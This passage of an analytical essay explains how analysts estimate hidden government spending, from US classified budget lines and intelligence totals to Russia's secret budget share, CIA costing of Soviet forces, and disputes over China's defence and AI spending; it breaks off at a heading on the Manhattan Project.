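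The $35.8 billion is a sum of lines printed in the budget documents, not a residual. For fiscal 2008 to 2010, Harrison could copy the amounts from the classified lines. Earlier documents did not always print those lines, so for 1987 to 2007 he subtracted the sum of the numbered lines in each account from the account's total. He then searched the accounts for code names, such as Link Plumeria and Black Light, and uninformative titles, such as "Special Update Program", and added those lines as well.

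The change of method seems to have caused a break in his figures. The Navy's classified research falls from $2.6 billion in 2007 to $1.4 billion in 2008, and the Army's falls from $0.2 billion to zero. The later figures probably leave out the Navy's code-named lines, which don't have the word "classified" in their titles, though the Navy may have nearly halved its secret research in a year. If those lines are missing, the 2010 total is more than $1 billion too low by the older definition.

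Harrison ranked the 2010 request as the second highest since 1987 after adjusting for inflation, about 1% below 2007. A missing $1.2 billion would be about 3% of the total, so the 2010 request may well have been the highest in that period.

The table also has an error for 2001. The classified research amounts for the Army, Navy, Air Force and defence agencies add up to $8.4 billion, but the total is given as $10.6 billion. Anyone who reuses the series should recheck the sums first. The series is also not adjusted for inflation. Classified acquisition roughly tripled between 1995 and 2010 in the dollars of each year, but only somewhat more than doubled after inflation.

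Despite this, the main result holds: classified acquisition was large, growing and concentrated in the Air Force's budget. But a change of a few per cent from one year to the next isn't good evidence of a change in policy.

### How much of the Air Force's secret money is its own

The Department of the Air Force, which contains the Air Force and the Space Force, publishes how much of its budget is pass-through funding for other organisations. Subtracting that amount from the department's classified lines should give an idea of its own secret spending. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* has tables of the pass-through and classified amounts.

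| Fiscal year, $ billion | Air Force classified | Space Force classified | Combined | Pass-through | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45.0 | 5.4 | 50.4 | 45.2 | 5.2 |
| 2026 | 48.0 | 6.6 | 54.6 | 48.3 | 6.3 |
| 2027 (requested) | 57.0 | 17.3 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 21.9 |

The combined rise in classified money for 2027 is $19.8 billion. The article's text gives it as nearly $9 billion, which is the rise for the Air Force alone, so its tables are a better guide.

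The differences in the last column are minimum estimates, because some of the pass-through money subtracted may be in ordinary lines rather than classified ones. If $10 billion of the pass-through money for 2026 was in ordinary lines, only $38.3 billion of the classified lines would belong to other organisations, and the department's own classified money would be $16.3 billion, not $6.3 billion. The differences are minimums as long as the two sets of figures cover the same accounts and the same stage of the budget, and treat reconciliation money in the same way.

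Splitting the 2025 figures by service shows how loose the minimum is. The Congressional Research Service attributes about $44.9 billion of the pass-through money requested for that year to the Air Force and $0.3 billion to the Space Force. Subtracting these amounts leaves the Space Force with about $5.1 billion of its own classified money and the Air Force with about $0.1 billion.

The Air Force figure is not credible. The service developed the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft in secret, and $100 million would pay for only a small part of such a programme. Either much of the pass-through money is outside the classified lines, or the Air Force's own secret programmes are under other titles, or the two sets of figures differ in scope. The published documents don't show which, so the subtraction gives almost no information about the Air Force.

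This method works much better for the Space Force, which has so little pass-through money that nearly all its classified budget lines fund its own programmes. If that is still true in the 2027 request, the Space Force is asking for about $17 billion for its own classified programmes, more than three times what it had in 2025.

### Why the figure jumped in 2027

The minimum estimate rose by more than $15 billion in one year, with $10.8 billion of that from the Space Force and about $4.9 billion from the Air Force. Some of the increase comes from how the table is built.

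The 2027 figures are the department's requests, while the 2026 pass-through figure is the amount Congress approved, which is often less than the request. Congress cut the 2026 pass-through request from $51.5 billion to $48.3 billion. The effect is clearer in the Pentagon's classified research lines, which rise by $21.5 billion, from $37.2 billion for 2026 to the $58.7 billion requested for 2027. But the Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2026 President's Budget* (2025) lists a request of $43.9 billion for 2026, so the increase from one request to the next is $14.7 billion, about a third less.

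Reconciliation money could also have distorted the comparison. It supplied $5.5 billion of the Pentagon's classified research in 2026, while the classified research requested for 2027 is all in ordinary appropriations. If the magazine left reconciliation money out of its 2026 figures, its comparison would overstate the rise.

The magazine's totals for the services almost certainly include reconciliation money, and its classified figures probably do too. It puts the Space Force's 2026 budget at $31.6 billion. With reconciliation money, the service's research and procurement came to $24.6 billion, which leaves $7.0 billion for pay, operations and everything else. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves a similar amount, $6.2 billion. If research and procurement are counted without reconciliation money, the 2026 remainder is $12.8 billion, about twice the 2025 figure.

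The Pentagon may also have moved existing programmes from open budget lines to classified ones. That would raise the classified total without any new spending, but open funding should fall elsewhere. The Department of War groups open space research in its own category, which grew from $24.6 billion to $28.0 billion. Research funding in the separate fund for Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system, fell by about $5 billion. A transfer of a few billion dollars is therefore possible, but there is no sign of one large enough to explain the jump.

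The most likely explanation is a large expansion of military intelligence, much of it in space. The Pentagon's request for the Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations, rose from $33.6 billion for 2026 to $50.0 billion for 2027. The request for the national intelligence agencies stayed at $81.9 billion, and the pass-through request hardly grew. We would expect this pattern if the new money was for systems that the Space Force itself will own. But the military programme covers every service, so the match in size could be a coincidence, and these numbers don't reveal what the systems are.

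Most of the growth seems to be in research, but some may be in equipment. The Department of War's *Procurement Programs (P-1)* (2026) shows the Air Force's "Other Procurement" account rising from $33.1 billion to $39.2 billion.

### Comparing the result with published intelligence totals

The United States divides its intelligence budget into two programs. The National Intelligence Program (NIP) pays for the CIA, the National Security Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and other national agencies, and the Military Intelligence Program (MIP) covers the rest. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the national agencies, lists the totals in *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*. The newest figures come from two ExecutiveGov news reports, *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations* and *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence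 Program Budget*, and from the government's announcements of its 2027 requests.

| Fiscal year, $ billion | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| 2027 | 81.9 | not yet known | 50.0 | not yet known |

An estimate from classified budget lines should not be expected to match the official intelligence total, because the two measure different things. For 2025, the Pentagon requested $89.9 billion in classified lines, and the government requested $101.6 billion for intelligence. The classified lines include secret weapons unrelated to intelligence, while the intelligence total includes unclassified spending and agencies outside the Pentagon. The two figures overlap heavily, but no public document gives the size of the overlap.

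The comparison still helps show what an estimate has left out. Harrison's estimate of $35.8 billion for fiscal 2010 was less than half of the $80.1 billion that Congress appropriated for intelligence that year. Even if all the classified funding he found had been for intelligence, at least $44 billion would have been in operating accounts, ordinary budget lines or other departments.

ODNI notes that the official totals also leave out intelligence-related work that some departments carry out for their own purposes. The boundary of the military programme is especially unstable. In 1994 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, described the programme's predecessor as a "loose amalgamation of activities" that could vary from year to year with the services' own decisions. In 2007 the Congressional Research Service was still reporting that some projects were treated inconsistently. Part of the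 49% increase in the military request for 2027 could therefore come from a change in what the Pentagon counts.

Even people with full access have found it difficult to add up classified spending. In 1991, the Senate intelligence committee drafted a bill to publish intelligence totals but left out the amount appropriated, because the money was in so many budget lines that the committee doubted anyone could add them up in time.

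### What leaks and accidents confirmed

On 29 August 2013, *The Washington Post* published parts of a secret summary of the national intelligence budget, which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had leaked. The summary put the fiscal 2013 request at $52.6 billion, the same figure as in ODNI's public table. The published total was accurate for at least that year, so analysts can reasonably use the totals for other years as a check.

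The leak also put the CIA's request at $14.7 billion. Nobody could have obtained that figure from the published budget, because the CIA has no line there and the total has no breakdown. The leaked request also differed from what the agencies eventually received. Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for the programme, and automatic budget cuts then reduced it to $49.0 billion.

In 1994 the House Appropriations Committee accidentally released the fiscal 1995 totals for national and tactical intelligence. *The New York Times*'s report of the error, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Budget Data*, put the whole budget at $28 billion. The first total the government released deliberately was $26.6 billion, for fiscal 1997, which is close enough to suggest that the accidental figure was genuine.

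In 2007, the office of the director of national intelligence accidentally left chart data in an unclassified slide presentation about contractors. R. J. Hillhouse, who wrote a blog on intelligence contracting, used the data to calculate a total of about $60 billion for fiscal 2005. The official figure for the national programme that year, released later, was $39.8 billion. No military figure for 2005 is public, but it was $20.0 billion in 2007. If the military programme was about the same size in 2005, the combined total was close to her estimate. As an estimate of the national programme alone, $60 billion would have been about 50% too high.

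These disclosures all concern intelligence, so they do not test the residual method on secret aircraft, missiles and other weapons, where it would be most useful. An analyst can check the arithmetic and judge whether the estimate is plausible beside the intelligence totals, but nobody has published a true figure for secret weapons spending to compare the estimate with.

### Where estimates go wrong

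Double counting is the easiest mistake. Adding the 2025 classified lines to the intelligence request gives $191.5 billion, which is meaningless because much of the same money is in both. Adding the Air Force's pass-through money to the classified lines that contain it also counts it twice. The mistake can occur within a single account, as in the Army example, where subtracting only the described projects leaves $35.8 million and adding the "Classified Programs" line to that would count the same money twice.

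A remainder can also come from an error in the documents. According to footnotes in the Department of War's 2027 procurement tables, another budget volume understates one Army missile account by $5.758 billion and overstates a defence-wide account by the same amount. An analyst who took the total from one document and the lines from the other would find almost $6 billion of apparently hidden money in the defence-wide account, when the Pentagon had only put it in the wrong place. Analysts can guard against this by taking both numbers from the same document and checking for a matching shortfall elsewhere before concluding that the money is classified.

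The administration requests some classified money after the annual budget tables are published. The 2027 tables, dated April 2026, don't include the $12.1 billion for classified programmes that it requested on 24 June. RadarOnline reported that figure, and the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) confirms it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's tables for the 2026 defence act list reconciliation money in a separate column, so a total depends on which columns the analyst adds. The committee put its changes to the classified programmes in a classified annex.

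Secret work inside ordinary budget lines is harder to estimate because subtraction cannot find it. The lines for Army applied research add up with a remainder of zero, and they would still do so if one of the 19 described projects were a cover for something else. The residual method therefore gives only a minimum, and the size of the missing part has to come from evidence outside the budget, such as factories, staff or test flights.

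Budget line titles can also change. If the Navy renamed a code-named project "Classified Programs", a total based only on labelled lines would rise without any increase in spending, while one that already included code-named projects would not. The break in Harrison's Navy figures suggests that including or excluding code names can change the total by more than $1 billion.

Careful analysts may disagree about which vaguely titled lines to count. "Special Update Program" clearly belongs in the count, because the Pentagon doesn't reveal its purpose. But the Army asked for $314.7 million in 2027 for "Technology Maturation Initiatives", a title that could cover almost anything and is probably just bureaucratic. The best practice is to publish two totals, one for lines labelled classified and another that adds the code-named and vague ones, and to list every line included so that readers can remove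 the ones they don't accept.

A count of labelled lines in a single document should be exact, but an estimate of what those lines pay for can be wrong by billions, as the Air Force's $0.1 billion shows. The method works best for tracking one consistently defined figure over several years, and worst for assigning a secret total to a particular organisation. Russia also publishes budget totals larger than the sum of their open parts, but its secret share is much bigger and its categories are less stable.

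### Whether a published total helps an adversary

The government long resisted publishing even a single total. In 1993, Woolsey was still warning the House intelligence committee that publishing one would lead to the disclosure of damaging details. The government rarely had to prove this danger in court, because most of the cases ended on other grounds.

William Richardson, a taxpayer, argued that the CIA's secret accounts violated the constitutional duty to publish a regular statement of public spending. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that he had no standing to sue because he had not suffered the kind of personal injury a court can remedy. It did not decide whether the accounts were constitutional. The Court acknowledged that if Richardson could not bring such a case, perhaps nobody could, and left the matter to Congress and the voters.

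Morton Halperin's case, decided in 1980, was about the CIA's payments to private lawyers. The appeals court also found that he had no standing on the constitutional question, but it examined the debates of 1787 and 1788 anyway. It concluded that the clause's framers had meant to let the government keep military and diplomatic spending secret. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the ruling suggests. The Congressional Research Service found that the debates were mostly about how often accounts should appear and dealt little with secret funding for intelligence.

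In 2005, Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists lost a lawsuit seeking the intelligence budgets of 1947 to 1970. The CIA had refused to release them, citing its director's legal duty to protect "intelligence sources and methods", and the court agreed. The government's position looks weakest in this case, because the oldest figure was nearly sixty years old and the government had already released the totals for 1997 and 1998, which would have been far more useful to an adversary. The lawsuits succeeded only once, when the CIA's director, without a court order, declassified the 1997 total in response to a suit the federation had filed under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records.

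In 1977 Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, testified that the totals for the previous ten years had contained no "conspicuous bumps". This weakened the better argument for secrecy, that a sudden rise in the total would reveal a new programme. In 1991 the Senate intelligence committee reported that publishing the annual totals since 1977 would not have revealed any secrets either.

A 2007 law required the government to publish the total for the National Intelligence Program every year. The total has never changed by more than 10% in a year since fiscal 2006, the first year in ODNI's table. The sharpest fall, in 2013, came from publicly known budget cuts. The details have stayed secret. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) ruled out disclosing any other classified figures from the programme. The Senate intelligence committee accepts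 the same restriction on its own disclosures in *Senate Report 119-51*.

Officials have since raised a different concern, that adversaries could derive secrets by combining many individually harmless figures. In March 2020 the Pentagon asked Congress to end the requirement that it produce an unclassified version of its five-year spending plan, arguing that "data mining tools" might let an adversary do this. The concern has some basis, because analysts also estimate classified spending by combining published figures. But the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Congressional Budget Office relied on the unclassified plan to work out the long-term cost of defence. A Pentagon spokesman then said that the proposal would not reduce the information already available, so it was unclear what the change would have protected.

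The military intelligence total is a better test of the old argument against disclosure, because it has now risen sharply. The Pentagon first published the total for fiscal 2010, at $27 billion, and said that releasing it did "not jeopardize any classified activities", as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. According to the Congressional Research Service, no law requires the disclosure. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives nearly the same assurance about a request of $50.0 billion, which is 49% larger than the previous one.

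A foreign analyst who compared that conspicuous increase with the Space Force's classified lines could reasonably conclude that the United States was planning a large expansion of military surveillance from space. The analyst still wouldn't know what the satellites could see, when they would be ready or how to hide from them. The Pentagon could legally have kept the number secret but published it, so its officials presumably thought an adversary would gain little from knowing only the scale of the effort.

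## Estimating hidden spending in Russia, the Soviet Union and China

Russia keeps more than a quarter of its federal budget secret but publishes the total, so outsiders can use the residual method much as they do with American budgets. The Soviet Union's announced defence budget was so unreliable that the CIA counted Soviet forces and estimated their cost itself. China publishes a defence budget that foreign analysts agree is too low, and its public money for AI comes from so many ministries, funds and companies that analysts don't agree on what to count.

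### Subtracting Russia's open spending from its total

In April 2022, two months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia's Finance Ministry stopped publishing actual spending under each budget heading, though it still published total revenue and spending. Observers generally assumed that the ministry wanted to hide the cost of the war, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2022).

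Russia's federal budget has 14 chapters, such as "National defence" and "Social policy", and the public can see only the unclassified lines in each. For 2025, estimates of the classified remainder depend on which documents an analyst uses.

| 2025, trillion roubles | Total | Open | Remainder | Secret share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, as amended in June 2025 | 42.3 | 29.8 | 12.5 | 29.6% |
| Actual spending, Gaidar Institute estimate | 42.9 | 30.6 | 12.3 | 28.6% |
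| The same total, with open spending from the draft law on budget execution | 42.9 | 31.6 | 11.3 | 26.3% |

The planned figures come from *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026), a SIPRI paper that draws on reports by Russia's state auditor. The Gaidar Institute, an economic research institute in Moscow, estimated actual spending but warned that it had only "fragmentary information available from different sources" (*War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High*, The Moscow Times, 2026).

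The estimate is sensitive to the figure used for open spending, as the last row of the table shows. The draft law listed about a trillion roubles more open spending than the institute counted, and using the draft law's figure lowers the secret share by more than two percentage points. A range of 26% to 29% is therefore safer than the institute's single figure. Even 26% is far above the institute's figure of 15.1% for 2021, the last full year before the invasion.

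Subtracting planned open spending from the actual total would give an estimate of more than 13 trillion roubles of secret spending, because it would count overspending on open lines as secret. The same mismatch can distort American estimates. For 2025, the Russian government planned nearly 3 trillion roubles of open defence spending but spent 4.34 trillion, according to Belkin (2026) in *Butter melted down into guns*. He calls this 151% above the plan, but it was about 151% of the plan.

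Analysts can also subtract by ministry instead of by chapter. For 2023, the Russian business news outlet RBC subtracted the roughly 25 trillion roubles that ministries and agencies had openly spent from total spending of 32.35 trillion. That left 7.33 trillion, or 22.6% of the total, a record at the time, according to Kommersant's *Доля закрытых расходов бюджета стала рекордной с 2005 года* (2024).

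### What the Russian remainder contains

The Defence Ministry's open allocation in a Russian budget covers only part of military spending. The 2027 budget openly allocates the ministry 4.89 trillion of 48.74 trillion roubles, according to 76.ru's *Путин подписал закон о федеральном бюджете* (2026). The government's note to the draft budget put national defence at more than 17.1 trillion, as reported in Kommersant's *Россия направит на оборону в 2027–2029 годах более 50 трлн рублей*.

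Cooper repeats the subtraction for individual chapters to find which ones contain the secret spending. At the end of each year, the Finance Ministry publishes a short "Budget for Citizens", which gives each chapter's total, including secret spending. The defence chapter for 2025 totalled 13.57 trillion roubles. Its open lines totalled 2.88 trillion, so the remaining 10.69 trillion was classified. That is about 85% of all secret spending planned for the year, though the two figures come from different amendments to the same budget.

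The other 15% or so, about 1.8 trillion roubles, was in chapters with civilian names. "Social policy" contained 242 billion of it, which Cooper judges to be clearly military. Another 217 billion was in "General state issues", which pays for part of the strategic reserves and for a secret research programme. The national security chapter contains the whole budget of a directorate that protects the country's leaders. Before the war, Cooper could calculate that budget by subtracting the civil defence ministry's known funding from the total for the subchapter the two shared, but he no longer can.

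The secret research programme, which funds basic research for defence and security, is the item closest to hidden technology spending and the one outsiders know least about. Cooper found no indirect way to establish its cost. He guessed 40 to 60 billion roubles a year or more, because programmes in the open basic research budget average about 40 billion each. This assumes that a secret programme costs about as much as an open one, but there is no particular reason why it should. Even at 60 billion, the programme would be less than 0.5% of the classified total. The disagreement over open spending in 2025 was more than 15 times as large, so the national residual could never reveal a research programme of this size.

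The remainder can also rise without any new secret activity. Before the war, the secret share peaked at 21.7% in 2016, when the government repaid defence companies' state-guaranteed loans early. The companies had presumably spent much of the money in earlier years. An analyst who read the peak as a surge in weapons production would have dated the production too late, and earlier budgets would have understated its cost.

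Moving an existing expense from the open budget to the secret one has a similar effect. The Gaidar Institute thought this had happened in 2025, particularly to social spending, because the open part of that chapter fell from 8.4 trillion to 6.5 trillion roubles. But the 242 billion roubles that Cooper found in the chapter's secret part would explain only about an eighth of the fall. Most of the fall must have had another cause, unless actual secret spending was far above the plan.

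### How far off the Russian estimates may be

Analysts who want a figure for military spending have to assume how much of the secret spending is military. Janis Kluge, an economist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, put the defence share at 80% in *An update on Russian military spending*, written in 2024. For 2026 he used 85% for the military as a whole, based on that year's budget law. The difference of five percentage points equals about 0.6 trillion roubles of the 12.3 trillion in secret spending in 2025.

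Timing can cause a larger error. Kluge's *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026* reports that 4.9 trillion of the 12.8 trillion roubles the government spent in the first quarter of 2026 were classified, a record 38.2%. A quarterly share is a poor guide to the annual one, because the Defence Ministry pays for many weapons in advance, early in the year. The classified share reached 33% in early 2023, according to bne IntelliNews' *Reading Russia's war budget*, but was 22.6% for that whole year.

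Kluge also suspected that the Finance Ministry had moved secret payments from late 2025 into 2026 to keep the 2025 deficit within its target. Secret spending had been surprisingly low at the end of 2025. If these delayed payments explained most of the first-quarter jump, growth should have slowed after March, but it hardly did. Military spending reached 10.7 trillion roubles in the first half of 2026, again 30% more than a year before (Kluge 2026, *Russian military spending soars, upending the Kremlin’s budget plans*). Subtracting his first-quarter figures leaves growth of nearly 30% in the second quarter as well. Some payments may have moved between the years, but most of the increase looks real.

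Two-thirds of this military spending is secret, which RMF24's *Ile Rosja wydaje na wojnę?* puts at 7.1 trillion roubles. That estimate still depends on Kluge's assumption about the military share.

The residual method cannot correct a false total. Cooper estimated Russian military spending in 2025 at almost 16 trillion roubles, or 7.5% of national output. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, put his ministry's spending at 7.3%. The agreement suggests that Cooper added up the budget correctly, but it doesn't show that the budget is complete, because both figures rely on data from the same government.

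German foreign intelligence estimated that Russia may have spent as much as $282 billion on its military in 2025, or 10% of output, compared with SIPRI's $187 billion, according to Defence24. Cooper lists some costs that his total omits. Regional governments spent about a trillion roubles on signing-on payments and on compensation for wounded soldiers and the families of the dead, and the federal budget gave 0.44 trillion to occupied parts of Ukraine. Adding both would close only about a quarter of the gap between his estimate and the German one. The rest would have to come from money outside the budgets he examined or from a wider definition of military spending. Estimates based on Russia's budget are uncertain by perhaps a tenth, and spending outside it could add another 50%.

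### How the CIA priced Soviet forces

The Soviet government also announced a defence budget, but it chose the number partly for political effect. The 1968 budget showed an increase of roughly 15%, but Western experts thought the real increase was about half that. The CIA instead used the building-block method, which starts from what a state has built or employs.

1. Analysts counted the missiles, ships, aircraft, bases and troops, using satellite photographs and other intelligence.
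2. They estimated what each item would have cost in the United States, including the troops' pay at American rates.
3. They added these amounts to get a total in dollars, which they could compare with American defence spending.
4. They converted the costs into roubles with a different exchange rate for each kind of item, or used rouble prices directly where they had them.
5. They divided the rouble total by Soviet national output to measure the burden on the economy.

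Satellite photographs showed submarines but not their prices, so the first step was much more reliable than the fourth. The official exchange rate was not useful because the Soviet state set its own prices. The amounts in *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967), which the CIA prepared for its director, Richard Helms, imply quite different exchange rates for different weapons.

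| Soviet programme, 1967 | Million roubles | Million dollars | Implied dollars per rouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow missile defence system | 100 | 165 | 1.65 |
| Interceptor aircraft | 300 | 720 | 2.40 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 140 | 340 | 2.43 |

If the CIA had converted the submarines' cost at the missile-defence rate, its estimate would have been 206 million roubles instead of 140 million, almost 50% higher for the same number of submarines.

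Calculating the spending's share of national output introduced another weakness, because the CIA also had to construct its own estimate of Soviet output at realistic prices. *Watching the Bear*, a CIA history of the agency's work on the Soviet Union, describes a "mostly abortive" early attempt to measure real growth from price indexes.

### The 1976 revision

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output spent on defence. A later joint report by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency put the share at 12% to 14% in the early 1970s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*. The earlier estimate must therefore have been around 6% or 7%.

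The CIA's explanation was that it had underestimated rouble prices in the defence industry. Suppose a missile would cost $2 million to build in America. Analysts who assume that a rouble buys $2.50 worth of missile will put its cost at 0.8 million roubles. If they then learn that the factory charges 1.6 million, their rouble estimate doubles, and so does their estimate of the missile's share of Soviet output. The number of missiles and the dollar estimate stay the same.

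The new prices also helped explain an old puzzle. CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* describes a Soviet economy about half the size of the American one that supported military programmes at least as large, yet defence seemed to take roughly the same share of output in both countries. That could be true only if Soviet arms factories were far more efficient than the rest of the Soviet economy. Once the CIA accepted that Soviet weapons were expensive to make, its estimate of the Soviet share rose, which resolved much of the puzzle. The revision made the Soviet Union look poorer but did not imply that it had more weapons.

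Some critics thought that prices could not fully explain the increase in the CIA's estimate. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* points out that the agency had also doubled its estimate of procurement's share of military spending, from about 20% to about 40%. For example, if the estimated total rose from 100 to 200, procurement would rise fourfold, from 20 to 80, while everything else would rise only from 80 to 120. The critics concluded that the CIA must also have raised its estimate of the number or quality of Soviet weapons.

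Most of the revision came from prices, although their arithmetic is right and a fourfold error in prices alone is hard to believe. If the CIA had suddenly discovered huge numbers of weapons, its dollar estimates should have jumped too, and a rough check suggests that they did not. In 1967 the agency put Soviet military, nuclear and space spending for 1968 at about $60 billion. American prices rose by some 60% between 1967 and 1975, and the intelligence agencies later agreed that Soviet military spending grew by nearly half between 1965 and 1975. Adjusting the old estimate for both gives about $125 billion for 1976. The CIA's *A Dollar Cost Comparison of Soviet and US Defense Activities 1966-76*, published after the revision, gives about $120 billion. The two estimates don't cover exactly the same activities, so the CIA may have added or upgraded some weapons in its count, but there is no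 sign that the dollar total doubled.

The dollar estimates priced Soviet conscripts at American pay rates. This made a large army look expensive, and a pay rise for American soldiers would have increased estimated Soviet spending. The CIA's first comparison put Soviet costs in 1976 at about a third above American spending, but a later one, in 1983 prices, put the gap for that year at 50%. By the 1980s the agencies had also moved the start of a slowdown in Soviet spending from 1976 back to 1974.

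An estimate of this kind can thus be accurate about quantities and still be wrong by a factor of two about their cost to the economy. To measure that cost, an analyst needs local prices, which more careful counting won't provide.

### The dispute over China's defence budget

China's official defence budget for 2024 was 1.67 trillion yuan, or $232 billion. Some American analysts and officials put actual spending at about $700 billion. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham (2024) agree that the official budget is incomplete but argue that the high estimates are badly wrong. They estimate spending at $471 billion in *Estimating China's Defense Spending*, about twice the official budget.

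Part of the gap comes from items China pays for outside its defence budget. Analysts usually add the paramilitary People's Armed Police, the coast guard, weapons bought abroad, some pensions, and military research funded through other budgets. Several of these have no published cost, so analysts have to estimate them separately.

Most governments, including the American one, also pay for some defence outside the defence budget. The study that puts Chinese spending at $471 billion criticises the $700 billion estimates mainly for adding such items for China but not for the United States. It calculates that China's $471 billion was around 36% of comparable American spending, which implies an American total of about $1.3 trillion. The Pentagon requested only $849.8 billion for fiscal 2025. Comparing $700 billion with that request makes Chinese spending appear to be 82% of American spending, more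 than double the 36% that the study gets by counting the same categories for both countries.

The other part of the gap comes from currency conversion. At the market rate of about 7.2 yuan to the dollar, China's official budget is worth $232 billion. But soldiers' pay and many other things are cheaper in China, so economists often use purchasing power parity, an exchange rate based on what money buys in each country. If goods that cost a dollar in America cost 4 yuan in China, the same budget becomes about $418 billion, although it pays for the same soldiers and missiles. War on the Rocks' *China's Defense Spending* (2024), a shorter article by the same three authors, criticises the high estimates for using conversions that emphasise low labour costs.

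Those who give high estimates also have a reasonable case. Market exchange rates understate what China gets for its money, especially in wages and construction, and a government that leaves items out of its budget gives outsiders reason to estimate them. In *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Beaver (2024) compares the dispute with the one over Soviet spending and argues that the United States must train economic analysts to do for China what the CIA did for the Soviet Union. Their work would help whichever side is right, because most of the argument is now about other people's assumptions.

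The Soviet case is weak support for a very high estimate of Chinese spending, because the same mistake would have the opposite effect. Before 1976, the CIA assumed that a rouble bought more weapons than it did. It was converting from dollars to roubles, so its estimate of Soviet spending was too low. Analysts of China mostly convert from yuan to dollars, so if they assume that a yuan buys more weapons than it does, their estimate will be too high. Low wages are good evidence about the cost of soldiers but weaker evidence about the cost of jet engines or advanced electronics.

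The three authors are more convincing on the comparison with the United States, because it has to count the same things on both sides whatever conversion is used. Their $471 billion figure is less precise than it looks. Their method appendix, *China Defense Spending Estimate Method* (2024), explains that the method produces a range and that they present one number for simplicity. The highest estimate in the dispute is three times the official budget, and the higher of the two independent figures is one and a half times the lower.

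### What China spends on AI

Analysts of defence spending at least have an official number to start from, but the official figures for AI cover something broader or different. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* reports that Beijing budgeted 1.24 trillion yuan for science and technology in 2025, a figure that covers every field. DefenseMirror's *China's Core Artificial Intelligence Industry to Touch $170B In 2025* (2025) reports that a research body under the industry ministry put China's core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for the same year. This figure is easy to confuse with the budget because the two are almost identical, but it measures the size of the industry rather than government spending.

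The most careful estimates cover only public research. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), combines Finance Ministry totals with records from two large grant programmes. It concludes that China's public spending on AI research and development in 2018 was of the same order of magnitude as the American government's planned spending for fiscal 2020. The figures date from well before the present AI boom, so they are more useful as an example of method than as a guide to current spending.

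The Science and Technology Policy Institute, another American group, repeated part of CSET's work. For one of the grant programmes, it examined about 50% more spending than CSET had but found substantially less AI research. The results differed mainly because the institute used a different rule for deciding which projects counted as AI, based on the American government's definition. A project that uses machine learning to inspect crops could count as AI research or agricultural research, and the estimate depended on thousands of such decisions.

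Besides research grants, China channels public money through government guidance funds, which are state-backed funds that buy stakes in companies. These funds had gathered 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments over two decades, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. That averages about $55 billion a year across all industries, from electric cars to telecoms. CSET thought that at most a few billion dollars a year reached private AI companies this way, and warned that such figures were probably overstated and should not count as research spending.

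Newer funds are more specific but no easier to add up. In January 2025, China set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) fund for young AI companies. Some of its capital comes from the third phase of the national chip fund (Cao, 2025, *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects*), so adding the two funds together would count that money twice. A larger venture fund is supposed to raise $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms (GZERO Media, *China announces a state-backed AI fund*). That averages $6.9 billion a year for all advanced technology, including the private money.

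The largest current estimate is a Bank of America forecast of $84 billion to $98 billion in capital spending on AI in China in 2025, including $56 billion from government and $24 billion from internet companies, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025). The government figure roughly equals the average yearly commitments to guidance funds for all industries. Either those funds now put a much larger share of their money into AI, or the bank counted a lot of money that reaches AI by other routes, such as local governments and state-owned firms.

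Spending by state-owned firms is hard to classify. Researchers at Renmin University expected the big technology companies and the three main telecoms operators to invest 490 billion yuan (about $67 billion) in AI in 2025, China Banking News reports. The three operators are state-owned, so one analyst may count their data centres as corporate investment and another as government spending. Adding the bank's government figure to the university's corporate figure gives $123 billion, well above the bank's highest total for the whole country, probably because both figures include some of the same money.

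Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, judges that government-led AI funding in China probably exceeds what American federal and state governments spend. That is plausible given the number of Chinese funds, but the evidence supports little more than a ranking. The published figures for government money range from a few billion dollars a year through guidance funds to $56 billion in capital spending. They differ by a factor of ten or more, mostly because they measure different things in different years. Agreement on whether a state telecoms operator's data centre counts as public spending would narrow that range more than better access to Chinese documents would. Satellite images can help count the data centres, but they don't show who paid for them.

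## How long past secret weapons projects stayed hidden, and what exposed them

Estimates of hidden spending are hard to check while the spending is still secret. Old weapons projects are easier to study because governments have since admitted to them and released some of the papers. The American and British atomic bombs, a British missile upgrade called Chevaline, and the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft give some idea of how much a state can hide and for how long.

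### The Manhattan Project in the Army's accounts

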